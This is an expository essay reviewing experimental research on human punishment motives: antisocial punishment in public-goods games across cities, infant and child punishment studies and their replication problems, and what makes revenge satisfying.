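Together, these experiments make it likely that punishment depends partly on the punisher's own interests. But the benefit that explains a motive need not be what the person wants, just as people can like sweet things without wanting the calories. Jordan and colleagues accept this, saying that punishers needn't be trying to signal anything and may be moved by moral outrage. People could want the wrongdoer to suffer for its own sake, and want it more in situations where punishing has usually benefited the punisher.

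If people stopped punishing once they were certain they had nothing to gain from it, that would be evidence against an intrinsic motive. The evidence so far shows that people punish less in such conditions but don't stop entirely. In the Zurich experiment, for example, some bystanders paid for punishment that the trustees would never discover. A stricter version would also hide each bystander's decision from the researchers, since bystanders might care what the researchers think of them.

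If people stopped punishing when they had another way to gain a good reputation or protect themselves, that would also be evidence against an intrinsic motive. When bystanders could earn a reputation by helping instead, they punished less, but most of the punishment remained. Researchers could run a similar test for self-protection by guaranteeing that the wrongdoer can't take anything from the bystander in later rounds.

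Perhaps the most direct test is whether people care who does the punishing. A bystander who wants to look trustworthy gains little if someone else punishes the thief, because the signal works only if others see him make a sacrifice to punish. If he wants the thief to suffer, he should be glad to let someone else do it, especially if he then has to sacrifice nothing. If people lost interest in a thief's punishment whenever they couldn't take credit for it, that would be strong evidence that they wanted the credit rather than the punishment.

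## Punishment of people who cooperate

Most of the people punished in these experiments had stolen or refused to share. But some players also pay to punish people whose generosity has just made them richer. This is unlikely to make the punishers look trustworthy, and it is hard to see why their targets would deserve it. Their behavior therefore gives some idea of what else people may want when they pay to punish.

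### One round of the game

Economists usually study this behaviour with the public-goods game, often with the rules that Fudenberg and Pathak used in Boston. Four players have 20 tokens each. Every token put in the common pot pays each player 0.4 tokens, and every token spent on punishment takes three from the target. A contributor loses 0.6 tokens on every token he gives, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

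Suppose that Anna and Ben give everything, Carl gives half and Dora gives nothing. The pot holds 50 tokens and pays 20 to each player. Anna and Ben then spend 3 tokens each on punishing Dora, and Dora spends 2 on punishing Anna:

| | Gives | Has before punishment | Spends on punishing | Loses to others' punishment | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
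| Carl | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Dora | 0 | 40 | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The punishment costs the group 32 tokens. The four players end up with 78 between them, two fewer than if nobody had given anything or punished anyone.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) defines antisocial punishment as punishing a player who gave as much as the punisher or more. Dora's punishment of Anna is antisocial, and it would also be antisocial for Anna to punish Ben. The definition compares the target's contribution with the punisher's and ignores what would have been fair. If Dora punished someone who had given a single token, that would also be antisocial, although many people might think he deserved it.

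### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran this game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and students never learned who had punished them. Students punished low contributors to a similar extent in most places, but antisocial punishment varied greatly, with the lightest in Boston and the heaviest in Muscat, Oman. In some cities, students punished those who matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as those who gave less.

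The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens in six of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Where antisocial punishment was common, low contributors who were punished also raised their contributions by less in the next round, perhaps because they could expect people to punish them for giving more as well.

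Antisocial punishment may not be the whole reason for the low contributions. Students in the cities that later had the most of it also contributed less in the first round, before anyone had punished. They may have expected it. *Homo homini lupus*, a review by Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), describes a Swiss and Russian experiment in which participants accurately predicted how much antisocial punishment there would be. Low cooperation is less likely to be the cause of antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment that varied how many players cooperated in a two-player game. Antisocial punishment was more common when more players cooperated, which also counts against the idea that people punish cooperators for being different.

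Herrmann and colleagues compared their results with two national measures. The first was how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second was an index of the rule of law, which covers the police, courts and contract enforcement. Students punished contributors more heavily in countries where either measure was low. They punished low contributors more heavily in countries where people strongly condemned such cheating.

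Sylwester and colleagues point out that antisocial punishment is also related to poverty, weak democracy and inequality, which tend to go together. This makes it hard to say which national difference matters for antisocial punishment. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China is an exception to the link with democracy, because it has few political freedoms but students in Chengdu did little antisocial punishment.

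### Revenge, and games that rule it out

Dora may punish Anna because she thinks Anna punished her in the last round. She can't be sure, but generous players are the most likely to have done it. Across the 16 cities as a whole, students who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. The link was clear in seven cities, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven.

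But revenge can't explain all of it. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers reanalysed the same data in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* and found antisocial punishment in the first round, when nobody had anything to avenge.

One-shot games remove the opportunity for revenge. Gächter and Herrmann (2006), in *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite*, had 566 people in Russia play a three-player version in which everyone could punish only once, at the same time. City residents aged 30 and over spent an average of 1.54 tokens on punishing each player who had given less than the punisher, and 1.19 tokens, or 78 per cent as much, on each player who had given the same or more. The proportion was 70 per cent among young villagers, 39 per cent among young city residents and 35 per cent among older villagers, compared with 23 per cent among students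 in an earlier Zurich experiment.

The Russian participants' average earnings were between 29 and 45 per cent lower when they had the option to punish than in the same game without it.

### Dislike of do-gooders

A generous player can make the others look selfish and set a standard they don't want to meet. Sylwester and colleagues mention an American experiment in which participants voted to expel the most generous members of their group as well as the most selfish. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of generosity, reports that people often refuse offers of help and dislike those who make them.

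If this were the main reason for antisocial punishment, the most generous players would be punished most. But Herrmann and colleagues found that in most cities, the more a player had given, the less students punished them. Bryson and colleagues report that the lowest contributor sometimes punished the second lowest, apparently to make him give more. That would be selfish deterrence, since the punisher could keep giving nothing.

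But Sylwester and colleagues describe a study by Masclet and colleagues that counts against both explanations. When players could only send each other reprimands, which didn't affect anyone's earnings, they reprimanded low contributors but not high ones. When they could take money away, they punished high contributors too. Players who resented high contributors, or wanted them to give even more, could have said so with a reprimand. Sylwester and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishers want to reduce other people's earnings.

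### Getting ahead, spite and confusion

People may want to reduce others' earnings to come out ahead of them, or they may want others to be worse off regardless of who is ahead, which is spite in a stricter sense. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) tried to separate these motives by varying the price of punishment. Participants in Zurich played a one-shot game in groups of three. Each chose whether to cooperate or defect, and said whom they would punish for each combination of choices the other two might make.

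For some participants, each token spent on punishment took 3.33 tokens from a cooperator or 2.5 from a defector, so punishing improved the punisher's position relative to the target. In this group, 34 per cent of the 47 defectors punished cooperators, and 40 per cent punished other defectors. For the remaining participants, each token spent took one token from the target, which left the gap between punisher and target unchanged. Only one of the 46 defectors in this group punished anybody.

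Cooperators, by contrast, almost never punished each other, and the share who punished defectors fell only from 68 to 60 per cent when punishment could no longer change the gap in payoffs. Falk and colleagues infer that defectors punish to increase their lead, while cooperators punish to retaliate.

In one-shot games, defectors might punish cooperators as advance revenge for the punishment they expect to receive. This result is also some evidence against that explanation. Defectors stopped punishing at the one-for-one rate, even though cooperators took about as much from them as at the better rate and so gave them about as much to avenge.

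The experiment is less conclusive about spite, because the same money also did less harm at the one-for-one rate, and a purely spiteful person might have decided that punishing was no longer worth it. Other experiments found that antisocial punishment continues even when it is expensive. In a Dutch study by Egas and Riedl, which Sylwester and colleagues describe, it made up 28 per cent of all punishment when punishing was cheap, and still made up 13 per cent when punishers lost three times as much as their targets. Nobody gains on their target at that rate, so those punishers were either spiteful or confused.

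Confusion is a poor explanation for most antisocial punishment. Falk and colleagues started only after every participant had answered questions about the rules correctly, and Gächter and Herrmann left out the 40 people who couldn't. If confusion had caused the punishment in Zurich, people should also have kept punishing when the price changed. But people who understand the rules can still punish out of boredom or curiosity, which might explain some of the punishment Egas and Riedl found at the worst price.

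A desire to keep rivals down could have evolved even if it never helped anyone cooperate. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, simulated a population whose members could cooperate, defect or opt out for a small fixed payment. Strategies that earned more became more common. Without punishment, 34 per cent of the population cooperated on average. This rose to 87 per cent when cooperators could punish defectors and no other punishment was allowed, as most earlier models had assumed. When everyone could punish anyone, cooperation fell back to 34 per cent. Each type did well by punishing whichever type threatened to replace it, so those who opted out did well by punishing cooperators.

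### When punishment makes the group richer

Whether punishment helps a group depends heavily on the rules of the game, even among similar participants. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online to play a public goods game and varied 14 of its features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They tested 360 versions in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

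They scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what the group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything, both without punishment or rewards. In the first wave of games, which covered 320 of the versions, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. In the most favourable settings, it raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43 per cent. In the least favourable, it lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44 per cent. The percentage changes in money are smaller. Under the rules of the game with Anna and Dora, the group's earnings would rise from about 107 tokens to 118 in the most favourable settings and fall from about 117 to 101 in the least favourable.

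Whether players could chat mattered far more than any other feature of the game. Punishment did more for earnings when they could, perhaps because they could agree on what to expect of each other and whom to punish. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could chat. Knowing the price of punishment, which economists have studied extensively, barely helped the researchers predict its effects.

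The rules of a game can affect how people punish, even in places where antisocial punishment is common. Fatas and Mateu ran two games in southern Europe for *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (2015). Antisocial punishment undermined cooperation in the standard game. But when the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, participants punished much less and punishment made the group better off.

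Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict how much groups would earn with punishment. The average forecasts of the academics and the public were hardly better than assuming that every game would turn out the same, and none of the 553 people did as well as the researchers' statistical model. If experts can't tell when punishment will help, players probably can't either. Someone who punishes in a game where punishment makes everyone poorer may still believe that it will do some good.

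### Costly punishment as evidence of desert

Someone who pays to punish wants something more than the money they give up, but that could be to get ahead of others or simply to make them lose money. A person can want others to lose money for its own sake without thinking they deserve it. Costly punishment is therefore weak evidence of a desire for retribution unless it is also clear whom the person punishes and under what conditions.

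The same is true when the target has behaved badly. At the better rate in Zurich, 69 people paid to punish defectors, and 19 of them had defected themselves. If the researchers had looked only at punishment of defectors, they might have counted all 69 as defending a norm of cooperation. Few people seem to single out the innocent, and Claessens and colleagues found nobody in their British and American samples who punished only players who hadn't stolen. More commonly, people punish the guilty and the innocent alike, as Sylwester and colleagues report Romanian students often did in one experiment.

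People who engage in antisocial punishment may also believe that their targets deserve it. A player who lost tokens for contributing little may feel that the others had no right to punish him and that they deserve the same in return. Punishment is classed as antisocial based only on what the two players contributed, so the label doesn't show whether the punisher thought it was deserved.

The cooperators' behavior in Zurich is better evidence of retribution than the fact that people pay to punish. At the one-for-one rate, 28 of the 47 cooperators paid to punish, almost always choosing defectors, even though this couldn't reduce the gap in earnings. Neither spite nor competition explains why they rarely punished each other. But the cooperators were the defectors' victims, and the defectors found out about the punishment, so some cooperators may have wanted revenge or hoped to teach the defectors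 a lesson.

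## Punishment by infants and young children

The adults in these experiments had decades of experience with punishment and had seen it stop bullies and cheats. Even someone who punishes in secret may therefore be following a habit she learned because punishment usually works. Young children have had much less time to learn such a habit, and babies have had almost none. If a baby wants a wrongdoer to suffer, it is probably not because she has worked out that suffering deters.

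That wouldn't make her desire a terminal value, though. A newborn will suck a finger as well as a nipple. Nobody taught her to, and she isn't thinking about nutrition, but sucking whatever touches her mouth is a simple rule that usually gets her fed. A tendency to punish could be a similar heuristic. A late start wouldn't show that a desire is instrumental either, since sexual desire develops years after birth and people seldom want sex only to have children. Evidence from early life is mainly useful for testing whether people punish because they have learned that punishment prevents wrongs.

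### Puppets who mistreat a wrongdoer

*How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others* (Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues, 2011) tested whether babies like characters who treat a wrongdoer badly. The babies watched two puppet shows. In the first, a puppet struggled to open a box with a toy inside. A second puppet helped, and a third stopped it from getting the toy. In the second show, either the helper or the hinderer dropped a ball. One new puppet gave the ball back, and another ran off with it. The babies then chose between the giver and the taker.

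Five-month-olds preferred the giver whether the helper or the hinderer had dropped the ball. Eight-month-olds preferred the giver when the helper had dropped it, but the taker when the hinderer had. Hamlin (2014) explains in *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants* that the researchers also tested whether babies might simply like one unpleasant scene to follow another. They had the victim from the first show drop the ball, and eight-month-olds preferred the giver.

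Hamlin suspected that the five-month-olds had forgotten who did what, so she repeated the first show up to 14 times for 55 babies with an average age of four and a half months. These babies did prefer the puppet who took the ball from the hinderer.

The babies might have liked anyone who seemed to share their dislike of the hinderer, without wanting it to suffer for what it had done. Hamlin mentions the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Another of her experiments with Wynn makes this more plausible. Babies of 9 and 14 months chose between graham crackers and green beans, then watched one puppet share their taste and another prefer the other food. The Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren’t Like Them* reports that they preferred a puppet who mistreated the one with different tastes. The mistreated puppet had done nothing wrong,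 so babies can like someone who harms a character they dislike without thinking the character deserves it.

Medical Xpress (2011) reports that the researchers also asked 64 toddlers under the age of two either to give a treat to one of two puppets or to take one away. The toddlers gave treats to the puppet that had helped and took them from the one that had caused harm. But an adult had asked them to take a treat, so their choice shows only which puppet they would rather take it from. They might have left both puppets alone if nobody had asked.

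### Punishing with a look

Eight-month-olds can't do much to a wrongdoer, but they can control where they look. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, used an eye tracker to let babies punish figures on a screen:

1. Babies learned that when they looked at an object for half a second, a stone fell and crushed it.
2. Two coloured shapes with eyes appeared side by side. In each of ten trials, the stone crushed whichever shape the baby looked at.
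3. The babies watched a 20-second film, three times, in which one of the shapes chased and hit the other.
4. They then had ten more trials with the two shapes.

If babies wanted to punish the aggressor, they should have looked at it more often after the film than before. In the first experiment the babies did, but the evidence was weak, so the researchers repeated the experiment with new babies. They also ran three control experiments, each with a change that should have removed the reason or the means to punish. Every experiment had 24 babies.

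The table gives a Bayes factor for each experiment. A value of 24 means the results were 24 times as likely if looking changed after the film as if it didn't, and a value below 1 means the results were more likely if looking didn't change.

| Experiment | What it tested | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Whether babies look more at the aggressor | 2.5 |
| Stone falls softly | Whether they just like looking at the aggressor | 0.27 |
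| Looking at a shape has the usual effect only half the time | Whether they just expect something bad to happen to the aggressor | 0.25 |
| Shapes have no eyes and don't move by themselves | Whether they are reacting to a collision, not to aggression | 0.60 |
| Repeat of the original | Whether the first result was chance | 24.4 |

In the two main experiments, the odds that a baby would look at the aggressor rather than the victim roughly doubled after the film. A baby who had looked at both equally often before the film would then look at the aggressor in about seven trials out of ten.

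When the researchers compared the experiments directly, the increase in the repeat was clearly larger than in the first two controls but not clearly larger than in the third, so the babies may have been reacting partly to a collision. Kanakogi and colleagues suggest that some babies may still have seen the shapes without eyes as alive.

The paper also mentions that the babies may have thought that if one shape had been squashed, the other should be too. Babies do expect people to treat others equally, and squashing the second shape for that reason would be closer to inequity aversion than to retribution. It is unclear whether the babies understood that they were punishing anyone.

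Kanakogi and colleagues infer that the motive for punishment is probably intrinsic, rather than a product of culture or a means to a better reputation. If the babies were punishing, they were probably not trying to improve their reputation, because an eight-month-old is unlikely to plan how to impress people. But they could have been following a simple evolved rule, such as "Hurt whoever hurts others," in which case their motive would be intrinsic only in the sense that they had no further goal in mind.

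### Replication

All this research assumes that babies can tell good characters from bad ones. The best-known evidence is a 2007 experiment in which Hamlin and her colleagues found that babies prefer a character who helps another over one who hinders it. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the result.

The largest attempt is by ManyBabies, a consortium of researchers who run the same experiment in many laboratories at once. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested hundreds of babies in 37 laboratories and did not find a preference for the helper. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, write that the reason is hard to identify. Babies may lack the preference, the method may have been poor at detecting it, or the COVID-19 pandemic might even have affected the babies'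 behaviour.

Smaller replication attempts have failed too. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, yet exactly half of their 32 babies reached for the helper. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to replicate a study that used the box show and found that 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but failed both times.

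Some of these failures may be due more to the methods than to the babies. Vaporova and Zmyj (2020), in *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents*, presented the box show on video and found no preference for the helper at 9 months, 14 months or 4 years. Four-year-olds surely know that helping is nicer than slamming a lid, so a test they fail is probably not a good test of whether babies know it.

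More recently, however, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, showed the ball scene to 24 babies over video calls, and 22 then looked longer at the helper. Woo and colleagues also say the preference is robust when all studies, including the failures, are combined. But one of the two analyses they cite is from 2018, seven years before ManyBabies published its result.

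The ManyBabies result most weakens the evidence from experiments in which babies preferred the taker. To prefer a puppet because it robs a hinderer, a baby must notice that the hinderer behaved badly and remember it through a second show. If babies don't reliably notice the bad behavior, it is harder to believe that they both notice and remember it. The result is less of a problem for the falling-stone experiment, in which babies watched hitting instead of hindering and the researchers measured where the babies looked instead of what they reached for. That experiment has succeeded twice, but both times with 24 babies and the same research team. Repeating it in other laboratories would be more informative than adding any further control.

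Even if infants reliably looked longer at one event than another, it would be hard to tell why. In *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* (Meristo and Surian, 2014), ten-month-olds watched someone hit or rob a character who had shared things out either fairly or unfairly. The babies looked longer when the victim had been unfair. They may have enjoyed seeing him get what he deserved, but babies also look longer at things that surprise them, so they may instead have expected people to leave him alone.

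Judging what someone deserves also requires keeping track of what they have done, and babies seem to do this only in very simple cases. When Woo and colleagues had one puppet behave differently once in five scenes, 11-month-olds showed at best a slight preference for the more helpful of the two puppets.

### Children who pay to punish

By the age of six, children will give something up to punish. In 2015 the psychologists Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken reported that six-year-olds gave up sweets to punish selfishness towards others. The review *Morality in the anthropocene* describes an experiment in which young children gave up the chance to use a slide in order to punish other children who had behaved badly.

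Such sacrifices are better evidence of a real desire to punish than a baby's glance, but they don't show the motive, in children or in adults. Children dislike unequal shares from early on, so a six-year-old might take sweets from a selfish child just to make the shares more equal. Children may also want other things more than punishment. Kanakogi and colleagues cite research in which children who could either take something from a thief or return it to the victim tended to return it.

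Six-year-olds also know something about what punishment does. Jessica Bregant, Alex Shaw and Katherine Kinzler asked children aged 5 to 8 to compare a place where bad behaviour led to punishment with one where it didn't. Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, report that these children expected punishment to stop the offender from misbehaving again. It was less clear whether they expected punishment to discourage others, an idea that may not develop before the age of 8.

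It is hard to find an age at which children clearly punish but have no ideas about deterrence. Babies are too young to have such ideas, but it is unclear whether they are punishing at all. Children who are old enough to punish clearly already believe that punishment changes the offender's behaviour. To find out whether that belief motivates them, researchers have to remove the chance of teaching the offender anything, as others did with adults in the hidden-punishment experiment in Zurich.

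In a 2021 study by Julia Marshall, Daniel Yudkin and Molly Crockett, children could punish a wrongdoer who would learn the reason for the punishment or one who would not. They concluded that children punish both for retribution and for the consequences. Punishing a wrongdoer who won't learn the reason can't come from a plan to reform them, but it could come from a habit of punishing bad behaviour. Parents and teachers nearly always say what a punishment is for, so a child may seldom have come across one that can't teach anything.

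### Three motives in a classroom

Twardawski and Hilbig separated special from general deterrence. In three German schools, 238 children aged 9 to 12 imagined playing a game with strangers in an online chatroom. One player, the distributor, had ten piggy banks and could give some to another player. The banks held random numbers of coins, so a distributor who ended up with few coins couldn't tell whether someone had punished him or he had been unlucky. The child then had ten coins, and each coin she spent took two from the distributor.

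Every child played four rounds. In each of them the distributor had 24 coins before any punishment and the other player had 6. The table lists the rounds in the order in which the children played them:

| What the distributor did | Who learned of the punishment | Average coins spent |
|---|---|---|
| Gave away half the banks, but had better luck | Nobody | 4.55 |
| Gave away two of the ten banks | Nobody | 5.10 |
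| Gave away two of the ten banks | The distributor | 6.18 |
| Gave away two of the ten banks | A bystander | 6.38 |

Children spent about half a coin more on secretly punishing an unfair distributor than on punishing a fair one who was equally rich. Neither deterrence nor a dislike of unequal payoffs explains that difference, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003). They spent about one more coin when the distributor would find out, and slightly more than that when only a bystander would. Some of the increase when the distributor would find out could be retributive, if children wanted the news to upset him. But that can't explain the increase when only the bystander would. Those children may have wanted to warn the bystander, or just to let him know that the distributor had been unfair, which would be a communicative motive.

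The fixed order of the rounds is a serious weakness. Average spending rose with each round, which may partly reflect a tendency to spend more each time. The largest increase came straight after the researchers told the class that other players would now learn of the punishment. This suggests that the children did respond to the rules, but the explanation may also have led them to think they should. Twardawski and Hilbig fixed the order to keep the task simple, and they left out comprehension questions so that it wouldn't feel like a test. The children rated the task easy to understand, but they could have done so even if they had misunderstood a rule.

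Unfairness does not explain most of what children spent in secret. In the first round they used almost half of their coins to make a fair distributor poorer, though he had only been lucky. They may have disliked inequality, or spent coins because there was nothing else to do with them, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect adults do in the standard bystander game. The coins were imaginary, so the children lost nothing by spending them.

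### Changes with age

Children seem to want wrongdoers to lose something at a younger age than they begin to care much about proportion. In an experiment by Craig Smith and Felix Warneken that Twardawski and Hilbig describe, children divided up unpopular tasks. Those aged 8 to 10 did so according to what people deserved, as adults do, while younger children were more inclined to divide the tasks equally. This is compatible with the evidence that children have retributive motives by about six, because a six-year-old can want a wrongdoer to suffer, whether or not he learns from it, without having any idea of how much he should suffer. The child's motive would then be closer to revenge on someone else's behalf than to just deserts.

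Younger children also care more about who the wrongdoer is. Six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish selfish members of another group, while eight-year-olds also punish selfish members of their own group. This suggests that the younger children aren't thinking only about what selfishness deserves, since that shouldn't depend on the wrongdoer's group.

Children can also consider a rule's purpose when deciding how much they disapprove of someone for breaking it. In the dissertation *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment* (Bregant, 2018), children heard about characters who broke a rule, such as a teacher's rule meant to keep books clean. They disapproved less when the character had respected the rule's purpose, regardless of what they assumed had happened as a result. Children who can consider the purpose of a rule might also be able to see when a punishment has no purpose.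 In the German classrooms, children punished less when nobody could learn from the punishment, but they still punished.

By the time children will give something up to punish others, they have had several years to learn from other people that wrongdoers should suffer. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* accepts that people have an intrinsic motive to punish those who break norms, citing hidden punishment by adults as evidence, but disputes that the motive is innate. A motive can be intrinsic without being innate. A child could learn from her parents to want punishment for its own sake, much as she might learn to love a football team.

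Comparisons between cultures could help show how much children's desire to punish depends on learning, but the experiments that separate motives have made few such comparisons. The classroom study took place only in Germany, and the gaze experiments only in Japan. Adult bystanders are far more willing to pay to punish selfishness in some societies than in others. If six-year-olds in those societies differed much less than the adults do, that would suggest that children start out with a similar desire to punish, which their societies then strengthen or weaken.

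## What makes punishment satisfying

In most of these experiments, psychologists infer what people want from how much they punish. They can also ask people how they feel once the punishment is over. If someone wants only that a cheat suffer in proportion to what he did, she should be satisfied once he has, whether she caused his loss or bad luck did, and whether or not he sees that he deserved it. Some retributivists would disagree about bad luck, because they think a wrongdoer deserves punishment from someone with the right to punish him, but even they wouldn't need him to agree that he deserved it.

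### Bad luck and revenge

Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, varied whether an offender suffered through the victim's revenge or through fate, and whether he signaled that he understood why. They then measured how quickly participants recognized aggressive words compared with other words. People tend to recognize words related to a goal more easily while they are still pursuing it, so quick recognition of aggressive words suggests that someone still wants revenge.

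The desire seemed to fade when participants had taken revenge and the offender signalled that he understood. Without that signal, according to In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, revenge did not make aggressive thoughts less accessible. This measure is indirect, though, because an offender who shows some understanding may calm an angry person without giving her what she wanted.

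*What makes revenge sweet?* (Jarrett, 2011) describes three later experiments in which Mario Gollwitzer and two other colleagues asked people directly how satisfied they were. In the first, 83 students believed that a fellow student had marked their essay unfairly, which affected their pay. Those whose marker then lost money in a lottery were as satisfied as those who could take money from him, as one would expect if they only wanted him to suffer. But among students who took revenge, those who received a message suggesting that he had seen his error tended to be more satisfied.

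In the second experiment, participants could not punish the unfair student themselves, but he could have bad luck in a lottery. They were more satisfied when he had bad luck than when he had good luck, but only if he also wrote that he had got what he deserved. In the third, participants could take raffle tickets from a greedy partner. Those who did were more satisfied than those who didn't, but only if the partner showed that he understood the punishment. Participants chose whether to take revenge, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

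The experiments disagree about whether bad luck is enough, but in all of them the offender's understanding made a difference.

### An offender who changes

An offender can understand why someone punished him and still think he did nothing wrong. *Get the Message* (2014), by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, separated this understanding from a change of attitude. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes one of their three studies. Students earned 10 cents for each anagram they solved, as did a partner who was really a computer program. The partner always solved one fewer but proposed to keep all the money. Students usually proposed an even split, and the researchers averaged the two proposals, so the partner typically got about three quarters of the money.

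Students could then reduce the partner's earnings. Some who did heard nothing back. Others got a message in which the partner said he had noticed the reduction and admitted to being greedy, but saw nothing wrong with that. A third group got a message in which he said he now saw what was wrong with being greedy.

Only the third version made punishment satisfying. The others left students as dissatisfied as people who had never had the chance to punish. The defiant message might have spoiled their satisfaction by provoking them again, but that can't explain why silence was no better. The third version was also the only one in which students agreed that everyone had got what they deserved. If they had thought a selfish partner deserves to lose money just for being selfish, his later opinion of his behaviour shouldn't have affected that answer.

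However, people may welcome the news that a selfish person has reformed, whether or not anyone has punished him. *Not revenge, but change is sweet* (Hechler, 2023) reports three studies with 824 people that separately varied whether the offender was punished and whether he changed. The offender's change made victims feel that justice had been done, to a similar extent with and without punishment. Punishment itself didn't produce that feeling, although in one study it made victims feel more powerful.

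This makes it risky to infer people's motives from their satisfaction. A woman might want a burglar in prison because he deserves it and later be delighted to hear that he has reformed. Her delight wouldn't show that she had wanted him imprisoned in order to reform him.

An admission of guilt may also satisfy victims because it restores their standing. In *Victims need more than power* (2022), Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues compared messages that empowered the victim with messages showing that the offender had changed morally. Both helped, but moral change helped more, so victims seem to want more than a sign of respect.

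If people punish in order to change someone, they might punish more when they know they will find out whether it worked. Participants in the game from *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* didn't, but an effect would have been hard to detect. Only 62 of the 203 participants punished anyone, partly because most players had been generous. Someone who hopes a penalty will teach a selfish player something may also not want to learn that it failed. The researchers also mention the possibility that a wrongdoer's change of heart satisfies a general wish for justice and has little to do with why people punish.

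### A happy prisoner and an unhappy one

Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, used a much more serious wrong to test the philosopher Michael Moore's claim that justice requires only that the guilty suffer as they deserve. Their 881 online participants read about David, who beat and raped a woman and served ten years for it. In the story, a head injury soon after the crime made it practically impossible that he would commit such a crime again, and research showed that his sentence wouldn't influence anyone like him.

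In different versions, prison conditions made David very happy, very unhappy or neither. He either wrote apologies to the victim and asked to work for an organization that helps abused women, or did neither of these things. Participants rated how far justice had been done, from 0 to 10:

| David's time in prison | Made no amends | Apologized and offered to help |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
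| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Amends raised the rating by more than a point, about twice as much as making David unhappy did. Bauer and Poama infer that suffering isn't enough for justice. But David lost ten years of freedom in every version, so the comparison shows only what extra misery adds to a long sentence. A retributivist can also accept that an offender owes his victim both suffering and an apology.

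The smaller effect may be more informative about motives, because David's unhappiness could not prevent anything, yet it raised the rating even when he showed no sign of having learned from it. Some participants apparently thought he deserved to be unhappy, whether or not it made him understand what he had done.

Respondents' general views depended on the question. When asked to describe the most important aim of punishment in their own words, 12 per cent mentioned suffering, 35 per cent deterrence and 23 per cent making the offender aware of what he had done. When they ranked five aims, 24 per cent put giving offenders what they deserve first, and 24 per cent put it last. Yet 70 per cent chose a number above the midpoint when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits. Bauer and Poama think some people assumed that question was about punishment already justified on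 other grounds. People can also believe that criminals deserve to suffer without thinking this is the main aim of punishment.

### Reward in the brain

Some researchers have studied punishment with brain scans instead of relying only on what people say. In 2004 the neuroscientist Dominique de Quervain and his colleagues scanned about 15 men in Zurich using positron emission tomography, which can track blood flow in the brain. Each man could entrust money to another player, who could share the proceeds or keep everything. If the other player kept everything, the man had a minute to decide on a punishment. His punishment points took money from the other player in some rounds, but in others they were only symbolic and cost neither player anything.

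The dorsal striatum, a brain region that helps process rewards, was more active when the punishment took real money from the person punished. Men who showed more activity there when punishing was free tended to spend more on it when they had to pay. De Quervain and his colleagues concluded that people expect satisfaction from punishing.

The scans can't show what the men expected to find satisfying about punishment. The same region responds to the prospect of winning money, which people mostly want for what it can buy. So a man who looked forward to the cheat's loss for its own sake could have a very similar scan to one who looked forward to teaching the cheat a lesson.

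The symbolic rounds provide some evidence about communication. The points expressed disapproval in both kinds of round, so the additional activity was related to the cheat's loss of money. The men may have wanted him to lose money, or they may have thought he would ignore a reproach that cost him nothing.

### Wanting and enjoying

People who expect satisfaction from punishing don't always get it. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), had students play eight rounds of an investment game with three other players, all simulated by a computer program. One simulated player urged everybody to cooperate and then stopped cooperating herself. In the first study, she ended up with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51.

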